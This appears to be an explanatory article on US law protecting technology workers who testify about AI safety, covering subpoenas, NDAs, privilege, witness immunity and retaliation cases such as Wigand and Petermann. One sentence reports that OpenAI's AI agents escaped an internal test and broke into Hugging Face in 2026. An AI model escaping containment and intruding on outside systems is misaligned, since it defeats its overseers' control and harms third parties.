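# Legal protections for technology workers who testify under oath about product safety

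## Who testifies about AI safety, and what a witness risks

No single American statute contains all the legal protections for technology workers who testify about the safety of their employers' products. Some protections come from judges, who have long had to decide when a court's need for evidence overrides a private contract. Others come from whistleblower statutes, which bar employers from punishing workers for certain kinds of reports. Since 2025, a few states have added laws aimed at AI companies. How much protection a worker gets depends heavily on who is asking the question and whether the worker is free to decline to answer.

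On 5 October 2026, three former researchers from leading AI companies spoke to the New York City Council about the dangers of the technology they had worked on. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were under subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily, as Gioino reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). The subpoenas required Kokotajlo and Turner to appear, and also gave them a possible reply if a former employer accused them of breaking a promise of secrecy, which was that the law had left them no choice. Coxon could not give that reply because he had volunteered. Willing witnesses sometimes ask for a "friendly" subpoena for this reason.

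### Where an AI worker may have to answer questions

A city council is one of the less common places for this kind of testimony. The main settings in the United States are these:

| Forum | Who issues the order | Oath | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before trial) | Usually a lawyer in the case, acting as an officer of the court | Yes | Contempt of court, with a fine or jail |
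| Trial | A lawyer, the court's clerk or the judge | Yes | Contempt of court; the judge can also send officers to fetch the witness |
| Grand jury (citizens who decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges) | A prosecutor, in the court's name | Yes | Contempt; in federal cases, jail until the witness answers, for 18 months at most |
| Federal agency or state attorney general | An official of the agency | Usual for testimony; documents may come with a sworn statement | Often nothing until the agency wins a court order, then contempt |
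| Congress | A committee, often through its chair | At the committee's choice | One to twelve months in jail on conviction, if the full chamber votes for contempt and a prosecutor brings the case |
| State legislature or city council | A committee, its chair or another officer, depending on local law | At the body's choice | Varies from place to place |

A witness's legal risk depends largely on whether he or she must answer to a court or to some other body. Section 2308 of New York's civil procedure rules, which the New York State Senate reproduces in full in *Disobedience of subpoena*, covers both. Anyone who ignores a subpoena from a judge, a clerk or an officer of the court commits contempt, and also owes the party who sought the testimony up to $150 plus any losses the refusal caused. A witness who appears but refuses, without reasonable cause, to answer a proper question can be jailed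 until he or she complies. The judge in *Calderon v Holland*, a ruling on Justia, explained that the rules for court subpoenas also cover depositions. Another New York judge, in *Manswell v Baptiste*, from the New York State Courts, complained that people ignore subpoenas in civil cases because they expect no consequences, and noted that the penalties include imprisonment.

In practice, the penalties can be slow. The law firm Schlam Stone describes a lawsuit in which an outside company had not produced any documents more than a year after receiving a subpoena, and the plaintiff had to go back to the judge to ask for sanctions.

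To enforce a subpoena in New York, a council, legislative committee or agency must take the extra step of applying to the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court. If the judge finds that the body had the authority to issue the subpoena, the judge must order the witness to comply. A witness who doesn't comply can owe up to $50 in costs and another $50 as a penalty, plus any resulting losses. As in a court case, a witness who appears before a committee and refuses without reasonable cause to answer a pertinent question can also be jailed, with a first review by a judge within 90 days. The procedure also applies to state legislative committees. Under the New York State Senate's *Subpoenas; oaths*, a committee's chair, vice-chair or a majority of its members can issue the subpoena, and any member can give the oath.

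The New York City charter lets any standing or special committee of the City Council require attendance and take testimony (American Legal Publishing). A spokesman for the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, told City & State (2026) that the Council had used subpoenas "on rare occasions". Her predecessor never issued one to the city's police, even after officers repeatedly failed to appear at hearings in 2023. But a subpoena can secure testimony before anyone enforces it. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to send representatives to the October hearing only after Menin had authorised subpoenas against them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, testified later that month, after a subpoena and a threat of further legal action, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

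Other cities have different rules. Under the charter provision in the City of San Luis Obispo's *Administering Oaths*, refusing to testify before the California city's council is itself contempt unless the witness has constitutional grounds. The best-known such ground is the right not to incriminate oneself, which a witness can raise in every forum in the table. Some councils can subpoena far fewer people. In *Matter of Massar*, from the New York State Courts, a judge read the law governing another New York city's council as allowing subpoenas to city officers and departments, but not to private citizens or separate organisations. So a worker who receives an order from a city council has reason to ask first whether the council had the power to send it.

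Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, became active in this field in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Alabama had acted in August, and its order shows how an investigation of a company can reach individual staff. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised any concern or complaint about the safety or security of any model testing, and to give each person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email address. The company also had to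 hand over all documents relating to those complaints and a sworn statement that its answer was complete. The order does not mention a penalty for refusal.

An engineer who complained only to a manager, and never meant to report anything to a government, could therefore be named in a state investigator's file. That could easily lead to an interview or a subpoena for the engineer.

A subpoena requires a witness to appear. Testimony given without one is voluntary and may be sworn or unsworn. A volunteer who takes the oath runs the same risk of prosecution as a subpoenaed witness, because a deliberate lie under oath about something material is perjury. At a New York City Council committee hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Administration of Oath* (2024), city lawyers had to affirm that they would tell the whole truth and "respond honestly to council member questions".

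### Four questions about any statement

Whatever the forum, a worker who is thinking of speaking about safety faces four legal questions:

1. May the witness speak, despite a contract that promises silence?
2. Must the witness speak?
3. Can the company, or anyone else, sue the witness for speaking?
4. Can the employer punish the witness at work?

Different bodies of law determine whether a witness may speak and whether doing so is safe. A witness who is allowed to speak may therefore still be at risk. Suppose a researcher wants to testify, "Managers released the model before the safety team had finished its tests."

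A researcher subpoenaed for a deposition generally has to answer the questions. A promise of secrecy to an employer is not normally an excuse, though some material stays off limits, such as the company's confidential discussions with its lawyers. To protect other confidential evidence, the company usually asks the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see or hear it. Witness immunity generally protects the researcher from being sued for damages over the testimony, but it does not stop the employer from firing them for it. Whether the employer may do so depends on other laws, which vary by state and by subject.

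If the researcher volunteers the same sentence to a regulator, the protection has to come from a whistleblower statute. Such statutes typically forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, a threat or another penalty imposed because someone spoke. Some also override secrecy agreements. But each statute covers only reports made to certain institutions about certain kinds of wrongdoing. A worker who reports the early release of a model to the right agency can still be unprotected if the release, however unwise, broke no law that the statute covers.

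Disclosures to safety groups are a harder case because these groups are not government bodies, so statutes that protect reports to the authorities will often not apply. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research examine AI companies' models and incidents from outside, sometimes at the companies' invitation. But an invitation to evaluate a model does not mean that every employee may share everything with the evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and that one of the three had been its point of contact with both groups. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

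Researchers usually take the greatest risk when they speak to a reporter. The interview is voluntary, witness immunity does not cover it, and most whistleblower statutes give little or no protection for disclosures to the press, although federal labour law protects some discussion of working conditions. Truth is a defence to defamation, but a company suing over a broken secrecy agreement does not have to show that the statement was false.

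Voluntary testimony to a city council falls somewhere between these cases, and the law on it is less settled. Before the October hearing, Menin encouraged current and former employees of the AI companies to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). The speaker's invitation was not a subpoena, so an employee who accepted it would still have needed an answer to the first question. Confidentiality lowers the chance that an employer finds out, but it does not by itself make the disclosure lawful.

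This is a general account of the law, not advice on a particular case. The wording of one clause, or the date someone left a job, can reverse an answer, so a worker who has been subpoenaed needs a lawyer who has read both the subpoena and the contract.

### What AI staff sign

Four kinds of contract term matter most. The most common is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which a worker promises to keep company information secret, usually even after leaving the job. Many NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, but often only if the worker tells the company first, which gives its lawyers time to object.

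A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism uses secret information. It tends to appear in the papers people sign when they leave, in return for severance pay or some other benefit. A former engineer who calls the company reckless, relying entirely on newspaper reports, may well have broken this clause without breaking an NDA.

Under an arbitration clause, the worker and the company agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause does not block a subpoena from somebody else's lawsuit, since it binds only the people who signed it. But a worker who later claims that the company retaliated for the testimony may have to argue the case in private, without a jury and with very limited rights of appeal, unless a statute sets the clause aside.

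Equity terms govern the shares, or similar rights, that make up a large part of pay at AI companies. These rights usually vest, which means workers earn them in stages over several years. While a company's shares are not publicly traded, its managers may also control when staff can sell them. This gives the company leverage over former employees that it can use without suing them. OpenAI's exit papers, which caused a public dispute in 2024, made departing employees' vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise the company.

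### Current staff, former staff and contractors

A subpoena binds a current employee, a former employee and a contractor alike. What each of them stands to lose is very different.

Current employees have the most exposure at work, because the American default is at-will employment: either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana is the one state with a different general rule. Elsewhere an employer needs no good reason for a dismissal, and a dismissed witness has to find a specific law that makes the employer's reason an illegal one. A current employee may lose unvested equity along with the salary, and a foreign researcher on an employer-sponsored visa may lose the right to stay in the country. On the other hand, lawmakers mostly wrote the whistleblower statutes with current employees in mind. (Those who testify as the company's chosen representative,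 as Morgan Dwyer did for OpenAI at the October hearing, are in another position again. They are doing their job by speaking.)

Former employees have no job left to lose, which may partly explain why all three researchers who testified in New York had already left. But former employees' NDAs normally remain in force, as do any promises they made when they left. They may also still hold equity, or want to work in a small industry where employers know one another. Whether a statute that protects an "employee" also protects someone who has left depends on its wording and how judges have read it.

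Contractors often have the weakest claim to protection. Some are self-employed, and others work for a staffing firm and may have signed secrecy agreements with both that firm and the AI company. The AI company can end a contractor's arrangement, or not renew it, without dismissing anyone in the legal sense. Some federal statutes cover contractors. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is narrower. Its AI-specific protection is for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a self-employed tester who does the same work.

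## Confidentiality agreements against the duty to give evidence, to 2002

An employee and a company can agree to keep almost anything secret, but their agreement cannot deprive a court of the employee's evidence. American judges still cite an old English maxim that the public "has a right to every man's evidence", and the duty to testify falls on nearly everyone, including people with no stake in the case. One reason is fairness to people who never signed the agreement, such as a family suing over a dangerous product. If a manufacturer could keep facts out of a trial by contract, it could pay everyone who knew about the danger to stay silent.

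So a promise of secrecy does not normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena. If an NDA has no exception for legally required disclosures, judges rely on the general contract rule that a court will not enforce a promise if doing so would damage public policy too much.

### How judges weigh a promise of silence

The usual statement of this rule is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not a statute, but many courts follow it, among them the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1992). A textbook chapter, RVCC's *Legality*, reproduces the test. A judge can work through it in four steps:

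1. Has a legislature made the term unenforceable? If so, the inquiry ends there.
2. If not, how strong is the interest in enforcing the term? The judge considers what the parties justifiably expected, what anyone would forfeit if the term failed, and any special public interest in upholding it.
3. How strong is the public policy on the other side? The judge looks at its basis in statutes and earlier decisions, whether refusing enforcement would advance it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the term.
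4. Does the policy *clearly* outweigh the interest in enforcement? If the two are close, the promise stands.

An AI company's NDA might forbid a former researcher to discuss safety testing, and a court might then order the researcher to testify about it. The company could hardly have expected its contract to overrule a court. It may have paid severance in return for silence, which gives some weight to enforcement in the second step, but the policy in favour of evidence is very strong and enforcing the NDA would directly defeat it. The company has a much better case if the researcher talks to a reporter, because no court needs the information and some of it may be a genuine trade secret. A judge can therefore refuse to enforce an NDA against testimony but still enforce it against an interview.

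A court can find the public policy in a law that is not about the contract itself. In *Bovard v. American Horse Enterprises*, a California case in the RVCC chapter, the seller of a business sued over unpaid promissory notes. The business made pipes and clips for marijuana smokers, which was legal when the parties signed. But the court found that the marijuana statutes reflected a policy against this trade, and refused to enforce the notes.

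A company risks little by requiring broader confidentiality than a court would enforce. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* that the law has no general penalty for putting an unenforceable term in a contract, although particular statutes may add one. Usually, the worst outcome for the company is that a judge declines to enforce the term. Few workers ever reach court, and one who reads a broad NDA without a lawyer may believe it is enforceable as written.

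### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown and Williamson

The best-known conflict between an NDA and a subpoena involved a tobacco executive, Jeffrey Wigand. He ran research and development at Brown and Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, from 1989 until it fired him in 1993. He signed confidentiality agreements before and after the dismissal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Case Marked by Series of Sound Bites*.

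The later agreement came out of a lawsuit. According to Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), Wigand complained about his severance package to a friend at the company, who repeated the remarks to Wigand's former boss. The company sued him for breach of contract and put his medical benefits at risk. One of his daughters had spina bifida, and Wigand reluctantly signed a lifelong agreement so strict that discussing anything about the company could have breached it.

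He then advised the Food and Drug Administration in confidence, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS management stopped the broadcast. CBS had never signed the confidentiality agreement, but according to the American Journalism Review, its general counsel feared a multimillion-dollar claim for "tortious interference", which here meant inducing Wigand to break his contract.

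Brown and Williamson sued Wigand in Kentucky that November for breach of contract, theft and fraud (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case*, 1996). A Kentucky judge also issued a temporary restraining order that barred him from talking about the company's research (Los Angeles Times, *OTHER NEWS*, 1995). The order made his position much more dangerous because breaking a court order is contempt and can lead to jail, while breaking a contract normally costs money.

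Meanwhile Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, was suing 13 tobacco companies over the cost of smoking-related illnesses, and he subpoenaed Wigand for a deposition. The subpoena conflicted with a Kentucky restraining order that required Wigand to keep quiet. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reports that a Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in Mississippi. Kentucky's Court of Appeals still upheld the restraining order on 29 November, the day of the deposition.

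Wigand's lawyer warned him that he might well go to jail when he got home. Wigand arrived very late at the courthouse in Pascagoula, where about 15 tobacco lawyers were waiting, by Brenner's account. He then testified, and the Mississippi judge sealed the deposition. The company immediately asked the Kentucky court to hold him in contempt, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

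The deposition stayed sealed for less than two months. On 26 January 1996 *The Wall Street Journal* published an extract, and *60 Minutes* then broadcast its interview, explaining that publication had changed the situation. But Wigand was still under the Kentucky order that spring. He spoke in public about the emotional strain of turning on his employer because he could not discuss the science of nicotine (Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Whistle-Blower's Star Is Rising*). The company's investigators had compiled a 500-page dossier on his character, and the Justice Department was investigating possible witness intimidation.

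The Los Angeles Times' *CBS Moves to Quash Brown & Williamson Subpoenas* (1996) noted that Wigand countersued, arguing that the contracts were invalid. In July 1996 lawyers began questioning him under oath in the company's office tower, for up to five days. The suit ended without a ruling on his argument because its dismissal was a condition of the tobacco industry's settlement with state attorneys general on 20 June 1997.

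Wigand's case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Mississippi judge decided that another state's court could not control a Mississippi deposition, without deciding that Wigand's NDA was void. The subpoena covered only his testimony, so it gave him no defense against the company's claim over the *60 Minutes* interview.

The US Supreme Court addressed the conflict between one state's gag order and another's subpoena in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998). Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineer who had studied vehicle fires, settled a dispute with the company. As part of the settlement, a Michigan court barred him from testifying in cases against it without its consent. Two people suing in Missouri over their mother's death in a crash then subpoenaed him. The Court held that the Michigan order could not keep his evidence out of their case, because they had taken no part in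 the Michigan proceedings. An AI researcher in the same position has a much clearer precedent than Wigand had.

### Speaking without a subpoena

Workers are best protected from an NDA when they are compelled to testify. They have less protection when they volunteer information to a government agency, and less still when they talk informally with lawyers for someone suing the company.

The leading early case on agencies concerned the drug company Astra. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, was investigating Astra over three charges of sexual harassment. In May 1996 a former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but could not share it because of a confidential settlement. The agency contacted 90 employees, and only 26 replied. Astra had made at least 11 settlements in which employees promised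 not to file charges with the EEOC or help anyone else do so.

In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc* (1996), Judge Selya, writing for a federal appeals court, weighed the promises much as section 178 requires. He reasoned that a ban on helping the EEOC could severely hinder an investigation that Congress had authorised. Lifting the ban would do Astra little harm, because the employees would still have settled their own claims. The court therefore upheld an order that stopped Astra from enforcing the ban.

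Astra had suggested that employees should wait for a subpoena. Selya rejected the idea that they should "speak only when spoken to" and ruled that they could volunteer information to investigators as well as answer their questions. He reasoned that the right to communicate with the agency protects the public, so an employer cannot pay an employee to give it up. EEOC guidance later cited the case and added that such agreements encourage future violations by making past ones harder to prosecute.

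The ruling had limits. The court left open whether a company may buy a promise not to file a charge at all, because the EEOC already had charges to work from. It also took no view on promises not to help other employees with their claims. And the argument depended on an agency with a legal duty to investigate the conduct in question. Someone who volunteers concerns about an AI model to an agency with no authority over AI safety would have more trouble using it. (Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission have since written some protections of this kind into law, including an immunity for certain trade-secret disclosures and a ban on contracts that impede reports to the Commission.)

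Lawyers preparing a lawsuit have no such public duty, but they often want to talk to a company's former staff before paying for depositions. In *Chambers v. Capital Cities/ABC*, an age-discrimination case against the owner of the ABC television network, former employees had agreed with the company not to reveal harmful information about their work there. Judge Broderick (1995) held that such agreements are against public policy when they are used to hide facts about possible violations of federal law, at least in depositions and the interviews before them. He accepted that employees can validly promise to keep real trade secrets "absent legal compulsion".

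But he would not let the plaintiff's lawyer tell witnesses to ignore their agreements, because that lawyer would then be deciding which secrets were legitimate. Instead he gave the company a choice. It could assure the former employees in writing that they would not suffer for discussing its policies on hiring, assignments and dismissals, or it could stay silent, in which case the court might infer that their evidence would have hurt its case. The company could limit its assurance to depositions and to interviews that its own lawyers could watch without interfering.

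Seven years later, investors accused JDS Uniphase, a technology company, of inflating its share price while insiders sold more than $1 billion of stock. Former employees were willing to talk but believed their contracts forbade it. One contract covered all information "pertaining in any manner to the business of the Company". Another banned any disparaging statement, and the investors said the company had required employees to sign it to get severance pay in a mass layoff. The investors could not yet force anyone to testify, because federal law prevents plaintiffs in such cases from compelling evidence until a judge has found the complaint adequate.

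Magistrate Judge Laporte (2002), in *In Re JDS Uniphase Corp. Securities Litigation*, allowed the investors to interview former employees. She approved ten questions, including when the employee learned of a fall in sales, whether managers knew of it, and why executives had sold their shares, and she allowed follow-ups on the same topics. The former employees could answer without breaching any confidentiality agreement, but they could not reveal confidential business methods or privileged legal discussions, and the investors could use the answers only in that lawsuit. She called the non-disparagement clause "plainly unenforceable" to the extent that it barred information about wrongdoing.

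One precedent, *Patton v. Cox*, favored JDS Uniphase. Earlier in 2002, the appeals court above Laporte's had let a man sue a doctor who had examined him and then voluntarily testified about the results before a medical board. The court said the doctor would have had witness immunity if he had been subpoenaed. Laporte distinguished the case because it turned on Arizona law and private medical information. Someone who volunteered information about a product could still expect an employer to cite *Patton*.

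Companies seem to have had little success using NDAs to exclude what former employees tell investors' lawyers. In *Brado v. Vocera Communications Inc et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a lawyer told the judge that she knew of nobody who had won that argument. But *Chambers* and *JDS Uniphase* were trial court rulings, which other judges are free to reject, and both concerned alleged violations of federal law. Lawsuits over injuries from an AI product often rest on state negligence and product liability law, so a former employee who talks informally to the injured person's lawyer is relying on a judge to extend those rulings.

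### What a subpoena does not override

A subpoena overrides a purely contractual promise of secrecy, but the law protects some information independently of any contract. The most important protection is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. When company lawyers question an engineer to advise the company, the privilege usually belongs to the company, so the engineer cannot waive it, even after leaving.

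Attorney-client privilege protects conversations with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told a lawyer that a test had failed may have to keep that conversation private, but can still have to testify that the test failed. Business advice does not become privileged because a lawyer gave it, and a company loses the privilege if it used the advice to commit a crime or fraud. A related protection covers "work product", the material lawyers prepare for litigation. A company can also lose this protection, for example by showing the material to an opponent to gain an advantage, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Berry* (2011).

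A judge can order a witness to reveal a trade secret if the case requires it, usually under a protective order. These orders often let the parties and their lawyers see "confidential" material but restrict more sensitive material to the lawyers. The witness answers in full, but the public, and sometimes the opposing party, does not hear the answer.

The government, not the witness or the company, controls classified information. A researcher who learned it on a defence project needs the government's permission to disclose it, even if a private litigant subpoenas them. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The government can also intervene in a lawsuit and claim that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security.

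In federal civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 sets out how to challenge a subpoena. A judge must cancel or narrow one that:

- gives too little time to comply;
- calls an ordinary witness to a deposition more than 100 miles from where he or she lives, works or regularly does business in person;
- demands privileged material, if no exception or waiver applies;
- imposes an undue burden.

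A judge *may* also cancel a subpoena that would expose trade secrets or other confidential research. The person who wants the evidence can still obtain it by showing a substantial need that cannot be met another way without undue hardship, and by ensuring that the witness will be reasonably compensated.

A witness who receives a demand for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and the other side must then go to the judge. But a witness who objects must still attend a deposition unless the lawyers agree otherwise or a court orders otherwise.

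None of this gives a worker permission to collect company files before testifying. The employers' law firm Littler concedes in a paper that confidentiality agreements are of limited use for recovering documents that may prove unlawful conduct. Still, a witness who answers from memory faces much less legal risk than one who has to explain why they downloaded company files.

### Why Congress treats privilege differently

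Attorney-client privilege is a common-law rule that judges developed for trials. The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set the rules for its own proceedings. Congress has long taken the position that judge-made privileges do not limit its investigations, so a committee can decide whether to accept one. Congress does recognise constitutional rights, including the right against self-incrimination.

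Congressional committees often respect attorney-client privilege, and companies can argue that they must. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep common-law privileges, and gave attorney-client communications as an example. But the Court did not need to decide that point, so whether committees must respect the privilege is still disputed.

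A committee may demand an answer from a former employee while the former employer claims privilege. The usual advice is to object and wait for a clear ruling. Under *Quinn v. United States* (1955), refusing to answer is criminal contempt only if the committee has first rejected the witness's objection and directed an answer. City councils cannot rely on Congress's position as easily, because their powers come from state law and city charters.

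### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have serious reasons to want limits on testimony. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards, and any fixes the company later makes to its own system won't change the stolen copy. A witness who describes how a company stores its weights, or explains an unfixed flaw in a filter that blocks weapons advice, could unintentionally help an attacker.

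Companies also hold users' private conversations, which users never agreed to have disclosed in court. Engineers may write fewer frank warnings if they expect every tentative concern to appear in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege rests on similar reasoning, because managers who fear disclosure may not ask a lawyer whether a plan is legal.

These are good reasons to restrict who hears the evidence, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a judge, who can seal a transcript, exclude technical details or let only the lawyers see them. The companies' best reply is that such restrictions sometimes fail, as the seal on Wigand's deposition did. A congressional hearing carries a further risk, because the Constitution prevents a company from suing a member of Congress who reads out a trade secret there.

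### A deposition about a launch decision

Suppose a family sues an AI company in federal court, claiming that the company released a model before finishing its safety tests and that the model harmed their son. Company lawyers had reviewed the launch. The family's lawyer subpoenas a former safety researcher who signed an NDA. The researcher's own lawyer checks whether the NDA requires notice of the subpoena and, if it does, tells the company. The company obtains a protective order for confidential evidence, but the judge refuses to cancel the deposition.

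| Question | Likely objection | What the researcher normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Had your team finished its tests when the company released the model? | NDA; trade secrets | Answers; the company can mark that part of the transcript confidential |
| Did you warn your managers, and what did they say? | NDA | Answers; copying a lawyer into an email does not by itself make it privileged |
| Did lawyers review the launch, and when? | Privilege | Usually answers, because the fact and date of a consultation are not normally privileged |
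| What did the lawyers advise? | Privilege | Does not answer unless the company waives the privilege or a judge orders it |
| What did you tell the lawyers about the tests? | Privilege | Keeps the conversation private, but still has to say what the tests found |
| Why did managers go ahead? | Privilege, in part | Gives the business reasons, and leaves out any legal advice that managers passed on |
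| How could a user get around the safety filter? | Trade secrets; security | Answers under the protective order, or waits while the company asks the judge for tighter limits |

Judges rarely attend federal depositions. Lawyers state most objections for the record, and the witness answers anyway. Under Rule 30, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to preserve a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has already set, or to ask the judge to end or restrict questioning that is abusive or in bad faith. A lawyer therefore may not give that instruction merely because the witness signed an NDA.

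The researcher should pause before answering any question about the lawyers, so that the company has time to object. Revealing the lawyers' advice could bring a claim from the company, because the researcher has no right to waive the company's privilege. If the two sides cannot agree, the family's lawyer asks the judge to compel an answer, and the company has to show that the privilege applies. The judge may read disputed documents in private before ruling. The state's privilege rules will generally apply, because the family's claim rests on state law.

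If the company defends itself by telling the jury that the launch was reasonable because its lawyers had approved it, the company will generally lose privilege over that advice, and the researcher may then have to describe what the lawyers said.

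## Protection from being sued, dismissed or threatened for testifying, 1959 to 2012

A researcher has to answer questions at a deposition, whatever an NDA says, but could still lose their job for it. For most of American history, courts would probably have allowed the dismissal if the job was at will. In 1959, a California court made an important exception for a man who said his boss had told him to lie to the state legislature.

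### Petermann and the dismissed witness

In 1955 a committee of the California Assembly subpoenaed Peter Petermann, who had worked for almost ten years as a business agent for a local branch of the Teamsters, a trade union. By his account, the branch's secretary-treasurer told him to give false answers and, the day before the hearing, called his work "highly satisfactory". Petermann told the truth, and the secretary-treasurer dismissed him the next day.

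In *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, the union won at first without a trial, on the theory that it needed no reason to end an at-will job. Justice Fox (1959) reversed that decision. He accepted the general rule but held that statutes and public policy can limit it. The policy came from California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to commit perjury or to ask someone else to commit it. If an employer could dismiss workers for refusing to lie under oath, it could make a felony a condition of keeping the job. Fox added, more broadly, that the law "must encourage and not discourage truthful testimony".

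Fox had to assume that Petermann's account was true. At the trial the union disputed it, saying that it had dismissed him for dishonest conduct and for making false statements about its lawyer. The trial judge believed Petermann and awarded him $50,000, made up of $32,000 in pay already lost and $18,000 in future pay. Justice Kingsley upheld the award on appeal in a second *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* ruling (1963), more than seven years after the dismissal. The union had complained about two of Petermann's investments, but his superiors had known about them for months, and the secretary-treasurer had suggested that he and Petermann go into a similar venture together.

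Later California decisions expanded the remedies available under the exception but limited the policies it covered. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court held that a dismissal against public policy is a tort, a civil wrong independent of any contract, so a worker can seek damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages as well as lost pay. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), it upheld a verdict for a manager whose employer had pressed him to change his account of a colleague's sexual harassment in an interview with a state investigator. But the court required workers to base their claims on a policy in a constitution or statute, so that judges could not invent one.

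In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said that his employer, an aircraft parts maker, had dismissed him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The court let him sue because federal aviation regulations, made under a statute, reflected a policy of keeping defective parts out of aircraft. An AI researcher who objects to the release of an unsafe model has a harder case if no statute or regulation requires the tests that the company skipped.

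Most states now recognise some version of the exception. In *Sides v. Duke Hospital* (1985), a North Carolina court applied it to a nurse who said that the hospital had dismissed her for testifying fully in a malpractice case after doctors and lawyers had warned her not to. Texas judges recognise a much narrower exception, for a worker dismissed *solely* for refusing to commit a crime. Judges in Alabama, Florida, Georgia and New York are usually said to have declined to create a general exception, although statutes there protect some workers.

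New York's position matters most for the AI witnesses of 2026. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), an accountant said his employer had dismissed him for reporting improper bookkeeping. New York's highest court refused to create a tort of wrongful dismissal and left the question to the legislature. A worker dismissed by a New York employer for testifying therefore needs a statute that applies.

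### Immunity from lawsuits

Judges have protected witnesses from lawsuits for much longer than from dismissal. Protection from lawsuits goes back to sixteenth-century English cases, and its leading modern statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Briscoe v. La Hue* (1983). An Indiana court had convicted Carlisle Briscoe of burgling a house trailer after a police officer testified that Briscoe was one of at most 50 to 100 people in the city whose prints could match a partial thumbprint. Briscoe claimed that the officer had lied and sued him for $100,000 under section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting under state authority.

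The Court held that he could not sue, even if the testimony was false. It reasoned that fear of a lawsuit would keep some witnesses from coming forward and lead others to shade their answers in favour of whoever might sue them, perhaps by exaggerating their doubts. An engineer who is certain that managers ignored a failed test might say only that "there may have been some concerns". The Court preferred to rely on cross-examination to expose bad evidence and on criminal prosecution to punish lying.

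In *Rehberg v. Paulk*, Justice Alito (2012) extended this protection to grand jury witnesses. Charles Rehberg, an accountant, had sent anonymous faxes criticising the management of a Georgia hospital. The local prosecutor's investigator then testified against him before grand juries, which issued three indictments that were all dismissed. Rehberg sued the investigator, alleging false testimony, and lost because the immunity that protects whistleblowers who testify also protects witnesses accused of lying about them. He could not get round the immunity by claiming that the investigator had conspired to give false testimony, since most witnesses discuss their evidence with a prosecutor beforehand and a plaintiff could easily call that a conspiracy.

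*Briscoe* and *Rehberg* interpret section 1983, which a private company would have little reason to use against a former researcher. The company would be more likely to sue for defamation, interference with its business or breach of contract, and state law determines whether witness immunity blocks those claims. Alito noted that the traditional common-law immunity covered only slander and libel, but many states have since extended it to other claims.

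### California's litigation privilege

California has one of the broadest versions, in section 47(b) of its Civil Code. In the case that defined it, Barry Silberg sued his former wife's lawyer over a psychologist whom the lawyer had recommended for a custody evaluation. Silberg said that the lawyer had called the psychologist independent while hiding an existing relationship with him. The usual test, as Justice Kaufman explained in *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990), has four parts. The privilege protects a communication:

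1. made in a judicial or similar proceeding;
2. by a party, or by someone else whom the law allows to take part;
3. to achieve the objects of the litigation;
4. with some connection or logical relation to the case.

Lower courts had begun to also require that the speaker meant to promote justice. Kaufman rejected this condition because any opponent could easily allege a bad motive and put the witness through the lawsuit that the privilege should have prevented. The privilege covers any statement that meets the test, even a malicious lie. It blocks claims for defamation, fraud, invasion of privacy, negligence and inducing a breach of contract. The only tort it does not block is malicious prosecution, which means bringing a baseless case out of malice.

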